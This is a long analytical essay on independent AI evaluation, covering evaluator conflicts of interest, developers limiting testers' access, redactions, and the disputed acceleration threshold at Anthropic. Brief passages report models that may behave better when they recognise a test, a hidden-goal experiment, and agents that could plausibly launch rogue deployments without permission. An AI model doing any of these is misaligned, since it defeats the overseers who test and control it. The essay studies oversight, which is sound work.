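The forum's standard for independent evaluations, AEF-1, has a checklist item on whether any evaluator *simultaneously* works for the developer or a direct competitor. It doesn't cover recent jobs or pending offers. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman reports that one of the evaluators behind METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was in talks with Anthropic about a job, yet the checklist recorded "No" for simultaneous employment. By comparison, the journal PNAS treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

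The job talks are the most serious of these examples, because a favourable report might have brought that evaluator a direct personal reward. The funding chain is weaker evidence, because donors would have to influence a report through two intermediaries. Social ties are harder to judge. Few people outside the developers understand frontier models well, so some overlap is unavoidable, but it is also hard to write that a friend's safety work is inadequate. If most qualified testers belong to the same circle, they may all be somewhat lenient towards the same companies. A developer would then not need to shop around for a lenient one, and comparing testers would not reveal the bias.

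Auditors' interest in repeat business is a separate concern. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues compared auditing regimes in nine industries in *Public vs Private Bodies*. They describe auditors chosen by the company they audit as lenient so that they will be chosen again, while publicly appointed auditors have to offer quality. These are idealised types taken from earlier research on auditing, and the nine case studies did not measure how well each regime worked.

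Testers address conflicts of interest mainly by refusing payment and disclosing their ties. METR has a conflict-of-interest policy and promises to report any conflict it cannot remove. Bak-Coleman cites METR's own disclosures for the job talks, so readers knew about them, but the evaluator still took part. Transluce has promised to publish what access it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how that affected its conclusions. Apollo secured the right to explain the limits on its work. OpenAI's terms also include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which could apply to some of the cases that AEF-1 does not cover.

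Refusing fees removes one source of pressure that almost every auditor faces. Disclosure does less, because readers learn that a tester might be biased but not whether the report is wrong.

### Seven differences from company audits

Research on auditors is useful for AI testing only where the two markets work alike. Most of the differences make it easier for an AI developer than for an audited company to get a favourable verdict, but a shortage of testers makes it harder.

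| | Company audits | AI testing in late 2026 | Effect on shopping in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obligation | Compulsory each year for listed companies | Largely voluntary | Less need to switch, but easier to avoid testing |
| Qualified examiners | Four large firms and many smaller ones | A handful | Harder |
| Standards | Detailed and long established | Few, and none for a pass | Easier once a pass matters |
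| Payment | The client pays | Fees for some; free access for others | Mixed |
| Legal liability | Investors can sue | Largely untested | Easier |
| Record of switches | Public notice in the United States | No general requirement | Easier |
| Exposure of errors | Often within a year or two | Possibly years, or never | Easier, except for faults that outsiders can test |

A listed company must be audited, so a manager who fears a bad audit opinion has to find a more lenient auditor. An AI developer can skip the test or limit it to questions unlikely to produce a bad result, which is easier than switching testers, so switching may be rare in AI. Public pledges have begun to make tests harder to avoid. Anthropic, for example, has signed a White House accord in which companies promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators. The choice of tester will matter more as testing becomes compulsory.

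AI developers currently have few testers to choose from. METR alone assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, and a developer that dropped METR would struggle to find a replacement with the same reputation. Newton and colleagues found more evidence of companies shopping for favorable audit opinions where auditors competed harder, so the shortage of AI testers probably protects their verdicts from similar pressure for now.

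Testers are in a weaker position, however, because there are so few developers. METR lists five with which it has run pilot assessments. In the illustration of DeAngelo's argument, an auditor with fewer than ten other clients gained financially by slanting a report. METR makes no profit from its assessments, but losing access to one of five developers would badly damage its work.

Standards matter because honest examiners disagree more when they have no agreed method. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that developers do not make standardised safety claims that an auditor could confirm or refute. There is also no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. In Skreta and Veldkamp's model, shopping for a favourable result is most rewarding under such conditions, even if every tester is honest. For now, developers cannot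 shop for an official pass, because METR's reviews are long, qualified judgements that no law converts into a yes or no. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers state specific safety claims for testers to verify or falsify. That would make lenient testers easier to spot, but it would also give developers more reason to shop for favourable verdicts.

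Nonprofit testers compare more favorably with auditors on payment than on any other point. Commercial testers such as Accenture compare less well on payment, because American law bars auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit, while Accenture's business with Anthropic goes well beyond evaluation.

Liability gives an auditor a reason to be strict even when its client would prefer leniency. AI testers have little experience of lawsuits over their findings, and the victims of an attack probably could not recover much from a nonprofit that had reviewed the model. Testers' incentive to be strict therefore has to come mostly from concern for their reputation.

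Changes of tester are also hard to see. When a six-week pilot is not renewed, outsiders cannot tell whether the developer was satisfied or angry. A public register would help, but the American disclosure rules did not stop companies from shopping for auditors. Researchers also could not use Lennox's method on the register, because there are too few frontier developers for the statistics to work.

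The last difference is how soon errors come to light, which doesn't always favor audits. A bankruptcy quickly exposes a mistaken clean opinion, while a developer might replace a dangerous model before it causes a disaster that would expose the tester's mistake. But outsiders can test a released model themselves, whereas they can't inspect a company's private accounts. If a tester wrongly reported that a model refuses to help with biological weapons, other researchers might find out within days.

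Hidden faults would be harder to find. Dillingham and his co-authors describe an experiment in which researchers planted a hidden goal in a model and asked several teams to find it. Only teams with the training data and the weights, the numbers that make up the model, succeeded, while a team that could only question the model failed. A lenient verdict on a model's hidden aims could therefore stand for a long time.

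### From a few testers to a licensed market

AI developers seem to do only limited shopping for lenient testers today because adverse findings do them little harm and they have few credible testers to choose from. The laws and bills that create licensed testers could change both conditions, particularly if a licence made an unknown tester's pass legally equal to METR's. Planned investment by Anthropic and Accenture would enlarge the market even without a law.

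The first few additional testers might have the largest effect, as the first nearby competitor did among New York's emissions stations. The number of testers matters even if all of them are honest. In the earlier example of honest testers who each caught 70 per cent of unsafe models, showing only the better of two verdicts raised the number that passed from 6 to 10.2 out of 20. With three testers, 13.1 would pass, and with five, 16.6. Real testers would probably make many of the same mistakes, so the true increase would be smaller. The FRONTIER Act would make it hard to hide a formal report, because the government would also receive it. But a developer could still try out several testers in informal pilots before retaining one.

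More testers would help, since 35 people at METR cannot examine every important model. In auditing, though, a large market gives firms many clients as well as many rivals, and DeAngelo's argument for auditors' independence depends on firms having many clients. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, so doubling the number of testers would leave each with about half as many clients on average, and more to lose from offending any one of them.

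## How developers limit what testers see

A developer that wants to keep its tester, or can't find a credible replacement, can still influence the verdict by showing the tester less. The crudest way is to refuse openly, which people notice. In September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute. The decision raised fears in Britain that only Washington would get to review frontier models, according to *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026). Smaller restrictions, such as giving a tester three days instead of ten, rarely make the news because the tester still writes a report.

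### Five ways to show a tester less

A developer can limit which dangers the tester checks for. Suppose 6 of the 20 unsafe models in the worked example are dangerous only because they can break into computer networks. If developers ask the strict tester to check for everything except hacking, the tester misses all 6 and catches 90 per cent of the other 14, so the number of unsafe models that pass rises from 2 to 7.4. A careful reader of the report would see that it doesn't cover hacking, but a customer who hears only that the model "passed independent testing" wouldn't know that hacking was left out.

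Cutting testing time has a similar effect. Suppose a model has a dangerous ability that is hard to bring out, and testers have a 20 per cent chance of finding it each day. They would find it 89 per cent of the time in ten days, but only 49 per cent of the time in three. That is almost exactly the gap between the strict and the lenient tester, although here the same people use the same methods.

A developer can also give testers only the final model, with the filters that customers will face. Testers can then check whether the filters work, but not what the model could do for someone who got around them or stole it. They also don't see more capable models that the company uses only internally. A model may also behave well because it recognises a test, and testers can detect this more easily if they can read the model's written reasoning. In its pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI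 early in 2026, METR received the raw reasoning and access to each company's most capable internal model.

Internal records matter most where the danger lies in how the company works. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of 2. METR also read the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic's central estimate there was just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true factor was above 2. METR used figures in the private version to calculate that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. A tester with only the public text would have known that the estimate was below 2, but not how close.

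Interviews help because a tester can follow up on an evasive answer. For its review of an Anthropic risk report in October 2025, METR used internal documents, written replies to its questions and conversations with key employees. Managers and lawyers can polish a written reply, and if they sit in on an interview, the employee is less likely to volunteer a problem.

Unlike the other restrictions, redaction comes after the tester has reached its conclusions, and it limits what officials, customers and courts learn. Under the Illinois Act, for example, state officials receive only a redacted audit report, so they may not see the evidence that alarmed the auditor before deciding whether to act.

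Showing a tester less doesn't always help the developer. In May, METR found Anthropic's evidence on automated research inadequate and said it would probably have rejected the company's conclusion on that evidence alone. It agreed that the risk was very low partly because of its own tests of the model and partly because nobody had publicly reported the model automating a major field of research. If Anthropic had kept METR from testing the model, the review might well have been harsher. Withholding evidence helps the developer only if the tester, or the rule that relies on the tester's findings, gives the developer the benefit of the doubt.

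### Why silence should look like bad news

Economists have a standard argument that companies with something good to show will show it without being forced. It goes back to Grossman (1981), *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), *Good News and Bad News*.

Suppose each AI developer has internal safety records that deserve a score between 0 and 100, with developers spread evenly over the range. Each can open its records without expense or effort, and nobody can fake them. If all kept their records closed, outsiders would assume an average score of 50, so every developer above 50 would gain by opening its records. The rest would then average 25, so those above 25 would open theirs too. This would continue until only the very worst kept their records closed, and outsiders would know that they were the worst. On this theory, a tester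 that is refused access should assume the worst, and developers who expect it to do so will open their records.

The argument fails if developers lose something by opening their records. Verrecchia (1983) showed this in *Discretionary Disclosure*, a model of managers whose disclosures could help competitors. If a developer that opens its records loses commercial secrets worth 30 points, everyone who scores below 60 stays silent. A developer that scores exactly 60 would be left with 30, the average score of the silent group. Outsiders can no longer treat silence as proof of a terrible record, because the silent group includes better-than-average developers. If the loss were 10 points, only those below 20 would stay silent.

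It also fails if outsiders can't tell whether the developer has any evidence to disclose, as Dye (1985) argued in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*. Suppose half of the developers never collected the evidence that a tester asks for, and that these developers would score 50 on average. Developers that do have the evidence withhold it if their score is below about 41. About 71 per cent of the silent developers then have no evidence, and the other 29 per cent are withholding low scores.

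Both problems apply to frontier AI. Rivals could use details of how a company trains its models, and criminals could use details of how a model helps with weapons. Developers have also not run every test an outsider might think of, so they can often truthfully say they have no data. A developer that fears what a test would show can avoid having that data by not running the test.

Honest and evasive developers can both cite trade secrets when they refuse a tester's request, so a refusal is a much stronger warning where real secrets are rare. Suppose a tester asks 100 developers for a set of records, and the 20 whose records are alarming all refuse. If half of the other 80 have real secrets in their records and also refuse, the tester gets 60 refusals, and a refusal raises the chance that a developer's records are alarming from 20 per cent to only 33 per cent. If only 5 per cent of the 80 had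 real secrets and refused, there would be 24 refusals, and the chance would rise to 83 per cent.

A binding law can give a developer a reason to stay silent that is missing from the economists' models, where the only penalty for silence is a lower opinion of the company. Suppose a law delays any model whose developer's records score below 40. Without the law, a developer at 35 would open its records if outsiders took silence to mean a score of about 20. With the law, opening them triggers a delay that hurts the developer far more than losing 15 points of reputation, so it keeps them closed. Outsiders may correctly guess that the score is below 40, but a guess doesn't trigger a law that requires a stated finding, unless the law counts missing evidence as a finding.

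### Terms of access in 2026

In October 2026, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish, because they feared the findings could reveal trade secrets. How much control they got varied considerably between arrangements.

| Arrangement | What testers could see | What the developer could remove or stop |
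|---|---|---|
| METR's pilot with four companies, February to March | The most capable internal models, their raw reasoning and other private information | Private information about itself; it could also leave unannounced |
| METR's October review of part of an Anthropic risk report | Only the internal version of the report | Any passage, or the whole review |
| METR's November report on Anthropic | Internal data and about fifteen staff interviews | Any non-public information |
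| Anthropic's terms for METR's embedded team, announced in October | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk staff see | Information in narrow, preset categories |
| OpenAI's terms for its embedded testers, announced in November | Whatever falls within an agreed scope | Confidential information; it could also ask for a delay |

Anthropic's terms for the embedded team are the most generous of these. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, a Ukrainian news report (Сизов, 2026), says Anthropic may remove, for example, customer data, legally privileged communications, and information about the design of its models. METR may publicly describe the redactions and call one unjustified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed. An excessive redaction would therefore embarrass Anthropic, though readers have to take METR's word that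 it was excessive.

The October review had much tighter terms. Jurkovic and colleagues described it as relatively lightweight and expected later work to follow different rules. They made minor changes after feedback from Anthropic, mostly to wording and clarity, but did not change their conclusions.

Under OpenAI's terms, the agreed scope of the testing probably matters more than the right to redact. A tester that has agreed to study one training run isn't entitled to see the next one. Transluce has promised to disclose any access that OpenAI refuses it, which would reveal refusals within the scope. But if the two sides dropped a question while negotiating the scope, the public might never learn about it.

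Some redactions are trivial. After METR's evaluation of GPT-5 in 2025, Sato of METR explained that the redactions covered details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning and some context about an interim report. He said none of them affected METR's conclusions or tone. The number of redactions is therefore a poor measure of how much a developer is hiding.

### Leaving without anyone knowing

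An unusual term of METR's pilot let each of the four companies withdraw for any reason until it approved the use of its private information in the public report. METR would not announce the withdrawal.

This could mislead readers. If five companies join such an exercise, and testers find one serious weakness at each of four companies and six at the fifth, the average is two. If the fifth company leaves silently, the published average is one, even though every statement in the report is still true. Nothing suggests that a company left METR's pilot, but readers can't rule it out, so they can't safely treat the pilot's four participants as typical of all the companies METR approached.

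Leaving silently also harms a developer less than seeking out a lenient tester. In the worked example, hiring the lenient tester reduced the developer's credibility by 5 units, but a developer loses almost no credibility if nobody can see it leave. If the pilot's findings had been able to delay a release, a company that expected a bad finding would have had a strong reason to leave.

METR wrote that the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability. It also said that its need for good working relationships with the companies had influenced the exit option, how readily it contested redactions, and which unflattering claims it included. Companies could redact or anonymise information about themselves, and METR noted this only where it judged the redaction highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. Several interesting supporting details were removed without such a note.

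The exit option may also be why the pilot happened at all, since a stricter agreement might have led to a report on only one company, or no report. Four rival developers gave METR access to their best internal models, and METR says they allowed it more direct access and more editorial independence than in earlier evaluations. The developers had no right to approve the industry-wide report, but METR sent them a draft a week early and made minor edits in response.

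### The redacted November report

The clearest case of redaction so far is METR's November study of how much AI is speeding up AI research at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff over eleven weeks, from August to October. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) quotes METR's list of what Anthropic offered, which included training metrics, benchmark scores for internal models and forecasts of a future model's performance.

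This was more than METR had expected. But Anthropic could decline individual requests, according to Brinsa, and METR neither asked for nor received the chance to try the unreleased models itself.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a multiple near 1.3 or 3. Part of the evidence is public. Scores on Anthropic's version of a combined benchmark index had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave multiples from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4.

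METR reported that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check it, though METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions. Mowshowitz points out that the redacted material includes an analysis of what might slow progress down. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended heavily on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

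The right to redact this report covered any non-public information, far more than the categories in Anthropic's October announcement. The work began two months before that announcement, so it may have been done under older terms. If so, a report under the new terms should contain fewer redactions, and readers can use the next one to judge how narrow the categories are in practice.

METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, which is where a second opinion would be most useful. Cotra, who works at METR, had argued in September that outside scientists should have to trust evaluators not to lie, but should not have to trust their judgement on difficult questions. If evaluators publish their evidence and methods, she added, a company will find it much harder to get away with hiring an overly friendly one. Heavy redaction removes that safeguard, because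 a lenient tester and a strict one could both publish a one-line conclusion and outsiders could not tell which had read the evidence properly.

The November report's conclusion appeared in full, although it was uncomfortable for Anthropic, whose chief executive had called in September for the industry to slow down. Calling the report a cover-up would therefore be unfair. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reported that the company was also about to sell shares to the public. That gave it more reason than usual to be careful with confidential figures, and training metrics would help a competitor. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but accepts them if they were necessary to get the report.

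The effects could be worse if test findings had binding consequences. Suppose a law required a delay whenever a tester found that research had accelerated past a certain point. A developer could remove the strongest evidence from the report, then tell a regulator or court that the remaining evidence did not support the finding. Using only the public figures, it could cite the estimate of 1.4.

### Parliament asks for the full text

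On 27 November, Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, asked Anthropic for the unredacted report. The company refused on 4 December. Its reply, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), says that the redacted information was highly commercially sensitive and could help other AI developers move faster. White, who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, also accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify, and called this a trade-off that the company was still assessing.

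Byrne replied the same day. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, Byrne (2026) argued that commercial sensitivity might justify not publishing the material, but it did not prevent Anthropic from showing it to the committee in confidence. He asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

Anthropic's stated reason for refusing, that the report would help competitors, applies less to the second request, because the committee would keep the report private. Of the hundred developers, fewer honest ones would refuse a confidential request than a public one, so a second refusal would be a somewhat stronger warning. It would still fall well short of proof. A committee of politicians can leak, and one leak would do Anthropic great harm. METR has also already published the conclusion that the evidence supports, so there is less left to hide than if the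 conclusion were secret.

None of these limits arose because a finding could delay a model. No law obliged Anthropic to act on METR's report, and the companies in the pilot faced no penalty for a bad result. The 2026 record therefore gives a baseline for how much developers withhold when an adverse finding has little consequence for them, but it can't show that binding consequences make them withhold more. Testing that would require comparing what the same developers showed before and after a binding rule took effect. The comparison would be difficult because access is already changing without such a rule. Anthropic went from having a veto over METR's reviews to having none within a few months, so a researcher who saw access shrink under a new law would be comparing that drop with a trend of increasing access.

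### What happens to candour when reports bring penalties

Other industries have had more time to learn how penalties affect what people reveal. In December 1974, a TWA airliner crashed into a mountain near Washington after its crew misunderstood an approach clearance, killing all 92 people on board. A few weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly avoided crashing. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

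The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a programme to collect reports of such near misses in 1975. But the FAA can also fine pilots and suspend their licences, which gave them a good reason not to report their own mistakes to it. In 1976 it handed the collection of reports to NASA, which cannot punish pilots and removes names before it shares anything. The FAA normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days, but this protection does not cover crimes or accidents. NASA has since received well over a million reports, though we can't tell from that total how many pilots would have reported without the protection.

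Danish air traffic controllers who reported a mistake used to risk prosecution and exposure in the press. Nørbjerg (2003), in *The Creation of an Aviation Safety Reporting Culture in Danish Air Traffic Control*, describes how a 2001 law made the reports confidential and protected the people who filed them from punishment. Reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year after the change. The law also made it an offence not to report, so protection from punishment can't explain the whole increase. Still, an increase that large suggests that controllers had been keeping many incidents to themselves.

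Companies may respond differently from individuals, so pollution law is a closer comparison. Oregon passed a law in 1993 to encourage companies to check their own compliance with environmental rules, and more than twenty other states followed. Some of these laws keep a company's self-audit out of court, and others waive penalties for violations the company finds and reports. Since 1995, the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has had a similar policy of reducing fines for companies that promptly disclose and correct violations they found themselves.

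The results are mixed. A 1998 survey for the National Conference of State Legislatures found no clear sign that the state laws led companies to audit themselves or disclose more. *Coerced Confessions* (Short and Toffel, 2008) found that facilities were more likely to report violations under the EPA's policy if they had immunity from prosecution for what they disclosed. They were also more likely to if regulators had recently taken enforcement action against them.

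Both influences make sense if a company compares the fine for confessing with the fine it can expect if it stays silent. Suppose a violation carries a fine of 100 units if an inspector finds it, and the chance of that is 20 per cent. Silence costs the company 20 units on average, so it will confess if the fine for a confessed violation is below 20. If a recent inspection raises the chance of discovery to 50 per cent, the company will confess at any fine below 50. Companies therefore become more candid as the penalty for violations others discover rises relative to the penalty for those they admit.

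Less encouragingly, *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) found that the violations companies disclosed under the EPA's policy were typically minor compared with those the agency detected on its own, and many concerned paperwork. Companies may have had more small violations than large ones, but some may have disclosed the small ones and kept quiet about the rest.

If AI test findings had binding consequences, developers would be in the position where people are least candid. Admitting a dangerous ability would delay their launch, while an ability they kept quiet about might go undiscovered for years. The remedy used in aviation would also work poorly here. The FAA can waive a pilot's fine and still correct whatever caused the mistake. A government could waive a developer's fine too, but it couldn't waive the delay without letting the dangerous model be released, and the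 delay is what the developer most wants to avoid.

### If the law requires access

A law could require developers to open their records. The FRONTIER Act would do this, but its fines of up to $1 million a day are modest. Two weeks of obstruction would cost at most $14 million, less than 0.3 per cent of the annual revenue of the smallest company that part of the bill covers. A court order would probably deter a developer more. Whether enforced by fines or by court order, a duty of access would stop developers from openly refusing or quietly withdrawing, and those with something worse to hide could no longer pass as companies protecting real commercial secrets.

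An access law would give testers a right to see the developer's records, but the developer would still decide which records exist. Employees who see a worrying result can discuss it aloud instead of writing it down. A company can ask its lawyers to direct a sensitive analysis and then claim that the results are privileged. It can also decide not to run the analysis.

The developer would also know far more than the tester about where to look, and a tester can't request a document it has never heard of. A developer can answer a badly worded question truthfully but unhelpfully, or deliver a hundred thousand files in the last week of the assessment. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of Hugging Face, responded to Anthropic's arrangement with METR by saying that an evaluator's expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

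Testers can be misled even when they have full access to a product. Governments were entitled to test Volkswagen's diesel cars, but software in about 11 million of them detected the official emissions test and reduced pollution only during the test. The American case began after researchers at West Virginia University measured the cars' exhaust on ordinary roads. An AI model might similarly behave better when it detects a test, even if nobody at the company designed it to.

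Embedding testers in the company helps with some of this, because people mention things in conversation that they would leave out of a reply to a formal request. Anthropic says it encourages its staff to share information with METR's team as they would with colleagues who work on the same risks. It does this voluntarily, and might stop after the first finding that delayed a launch. Even a law requiring employees to answer testers' questions could hardly make them raise problems the testers hadn't thought to ask about.

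## How findings become vaguer

Even a tester with full access has to describe its findings in words, and a binding rule applies only to some wordings. If a law delays the release of models that give amateurs "substantial" help with a biological weapon, a report that says "moderate" lets the developer avoid the delay, just as a report of no help would. The developer can ask for the milder word when it comments on a draft, without anyone having to write anything false.

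### One trial, two reports

Suppose a law bars the release of any model that, according to its tester, at least doubles an amateur's chance of making a dangerous virus. The tester can't let amateurs try that, so it gives 120 of them a harmless laboratory task that needs similar skills. Of the 60 who use the model, 27 (45 per cent) succeed, compared with 12 (20 per cent) of the 60 who use only the internet. The model has multiplied the success rate by 2.25.

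The tester could report, "The model raised amateurs' success rate from 20 to 45 per cent. We find that it at least doubles an amateur's chance of making a dangerous virus." The developer would then have to hold the model back.

Or the tester could report: "Participants who used the model did better on a stand-in task. The size of the effect is uncertain, with plausible values between 1.3 and 4. We did not test work with real viruses, and we rate the model's help as moderate." Every sentence is true or at least defensible, and the developer could launch the next day.

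The milder report combines several ways of softening a finding, and any of those in the table might be enough without the others.

| Way of softening | Possible wording | Why the law doesn't apply |
|---|---|---|
| A milder category | "The model gives moderate help" | The law doesn't mention moderate help |
| A result just under the threshold | "The model raised the success rate 1.9 times" | 1.9 is less than 2 |
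| A range in place of an estimate | "The multiple is probably between 1.3 and 4" | Part of the range is below 2 |
| A narrower claim | "The model helped with a stand-in task" | The law is about viruses |
| Silence | "With the model, 45 per cent succeeded" | Without the other group's 20 per cent, nobody can work out the multiple |

Suppose the graders disagreed about four of the 27 successes. If the tester counts those four as failures, 23 people succeeded with the model, or 38 per cent, and the multiple drops to 1.9. Both ways of counting are reasonable, but a tester that chose between them after seeing the results would also be choosing whether the model could go on sale.

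The range is harder to object to, because it is the trial's 95 per cent confidence interval, which a careful tester ought to publish. A trial of 120 people is too small to settle whether the true multiple is above 2. A tester that reported a doubling only when the whole range lay above 2 would need about 1,450 people in each group, assuming the same success rates as in the trial. No tester is likely to recruit 2,900 amateurs before a launch, so a very cautious tester might never trigger the law.

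### Grades in company audits

Auditors have long graded flaws in companies' internal controls, and the grades carry different consequences. A material weakness leads to an adverse opinion, while a significant deficiency does not. The auditor tells the company's audit committee about a significant deficiency, but the company doesn't normally have to publish it, so investors may not hear about a flaw that is given this grade.

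A flaw is a material weakness if there is a reasonable possibility that it will let a material error into the accounts, so the auditor must judge how likely an error is and how large it could be. Suppose an error of $5 million would matter to a company's investors, and the company's stock-taking missed an error of $3 million last year. The flaw is a material weakness if the auditor thinks it could let through an error of $6 million, but only a significant deficiency if the auditor thinks the most it could let through is $4 million. The estimate is hard to check because the larger error never happened.

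Newton and colleagues found cases where accounts were wrong even though auditors had issued a clean report on controls. Some of those auditors may have found the flaw in the controls and graded it too gently. Others probably never found it, so we can't tell from these cases how much auditors softened their findings.

Auditors make a similar distinction. They can qualify an opinion by writing that the accounts are fair except for a stated problem, or they can leave the opinion unqualified and add an explanatory paragraph that draws attention to an issue. In the United States, a going-concern warning normally goes in an explanatory paragraph, so an auditor can give a company an unqualified opinion and warn in the same document that it may not survive the year.

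Until the late 1980s, American auditors often qualified their opinion over such a large uncertainty. A loan agreement that barred only a "qualified" opinion would arguably have stopped covering going-concern warnings when the standard changed, even though the borrower's finances were no better. Lenders now commonly name them in the contract.

### What METR left out

METR has been unusually open about how its relations with developers affect what it writes. In its May 2026 report on the pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR said it had sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that mattered little to its main conclusions. It had also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies. METR still stood by its conclusions. The main one was that the companies' AI agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments (groups of agents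 running without anyone's knowledge or permission) but could not have made them very hard to shut down.

Any careful writer drops weak claims that don't matter much. The danger is that a tester might drop only the unflattering ones and keep equally weak claims that make the company look good. METR did not say it had done this, but it listed these omissions among the effects of needing good working relationships.

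Small omissions can also add up. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a company's monitoring is poor. A clue that is twice as likely to turn up where monitoring is poor as where it is good raises that chance to 33 per cent, which is too low to support an accusation. Three independent clues of the same strength raise it to 67 per cent. A tester that judged each clue separately might leave out all three, and its readers would think the monitoring was probably fine.

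Avoiding comparisons is easier to justify. In a post on the forum LessWrong, Buck, who works at Redwood Research, describes METR's report as deliberately very hard to use for comparing companies. He argues that comparisons put pressure on the worst company but also discourage developers from sharing private information with a tester. If METR had ranked the four companies, the one that expected to come last might have withdrawn before publication.

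According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic dropped a planned check partway through the November study of research at the company. The check would have examined how Anthropic divides its computing power between making models more capable and making them safe. METR had not reached any conclusion, but Anthropic presumably knew roughly what the check would show. METR disclosed the change, so readers know not to infer an answer from the omission. METR also acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

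In September, more than a hundred researchers and practitioners asked for protection from this kind of pressure in an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The letter calls on developers to leave evaluators in full editorial control and not to retaliate against unflattering conclusions. It also asks for funding arrangements that would continue after a harsh report. Of these, the funding arrangements are the easiest to check. A promise not to retaliate would be hard to enforce, because a developer doesn't have to explain why it didn't renew a pilot.

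### The early-warning threshold

The clearest dispute over wording in 2026 concerns how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. The company's policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI", which appears to be the early-warning threshold that METR discussed in November. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises the definition in force since July: for the threshold to be met, Anthropic has to observe or expect its overall capabilities to be improving twice as fast as in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to research. The acceleration must also plausibly come from AI automating the research rather than from extra computing power or other inputs.

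This definition was new. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists an updated threshold for automated research among recent policy changes. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, noticed that the definitions had gone from simple statements to more detailed ones. Extra detail can make a threshold harder to dodge, but it also adds conditions that people can dispute.

Anthropic said publicly in August that AI had not yet sped up its research by a factor of 2, and Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) repeated this to investors. The private version put the central estimate just below 2, and METR calculated that one leading indicator implied 1.97. METR objected that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two", as Brinsa recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*.

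METR was right about what readers would learn. Someone who reads "not yet by a factor of 2" could imagine 1.3 as easily as 1.97, and the difference between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with the uncertainty in any such estimate. But Anthropic has a reasonable defence, because its threshold was 2, its best estimate was below that, and it thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. A company asking whether it has crossed a line should be allowed to answer "probably not". However, Anthropic left the "probably" out of its public wording, and that is the part that matters most for a threshold meant to give early warning.

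The wording kept changing during the autumn. Mowshowitz points out that in late September, Anthropic gave the speed-up as "at least" 1.5 in the document it published with its model Claude Opus 5.5. In early November, Anthropic wrote in the filing for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. That same week, METR published its view that the models Anthropic had on 15 July had plausibly already crossed it. A day later, Cotra wrote that she read the public text as showing that Anthropic had crossed it. She works at METR but had not worked on the study or seen the redacted evidence.

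These statements do not all measure exactly the same thing, but a true factor of 1.97 would be consistent with all of Anthropic's. If the true factor were 2.3, "not yet by a factor of 2" would be false, but "at least 1.5" would still be true. A developer that wanted to avoid being wrong would choose a lower bound like that, and a regulator would learn very little from it about whether the company was close to a threshold of 2.

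METR's estimate doesn't settle the dispute, because it measures something slightly different from what the policy describes. METR measures a doubling against Anthropic's progress between March 2024 and October 2025, whereas the policy's baseline is the *fastest* sustained period before AI contributed much. If progress in that period was 20 per cent faster than METR's baseline, a doubling by METR's measure is only a factor of 1.67 by Anthropic's. METR's estimate also concerns well-specified tasks, whereas the policy is about capabilities overall.

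It also matters how much of the acceleration AI caused. METR guessed about 80 per cent, so if progress had doubled, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the old rate. On a strict reading, that is not a doubling due to AI. But the policy, as Cotra summarises it, requires only that the acceleration be *plausibly* attributable to AI, and 80 per cent would surely satisfy that. Two honest readers could therefore accept the same figures and reach opposite conclusions.

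METR's own verdict would probably not trigger a binding rule either. If a law applied when a tester "finds that a developer has crossed" a threshold, a finding that a crossing was "plausible" would leave the developer free to carry on. But METR had good reason to choose that word, because much of its evidence was ambiguous and the people who worked on the study did not all agree.

### The case for precise claims

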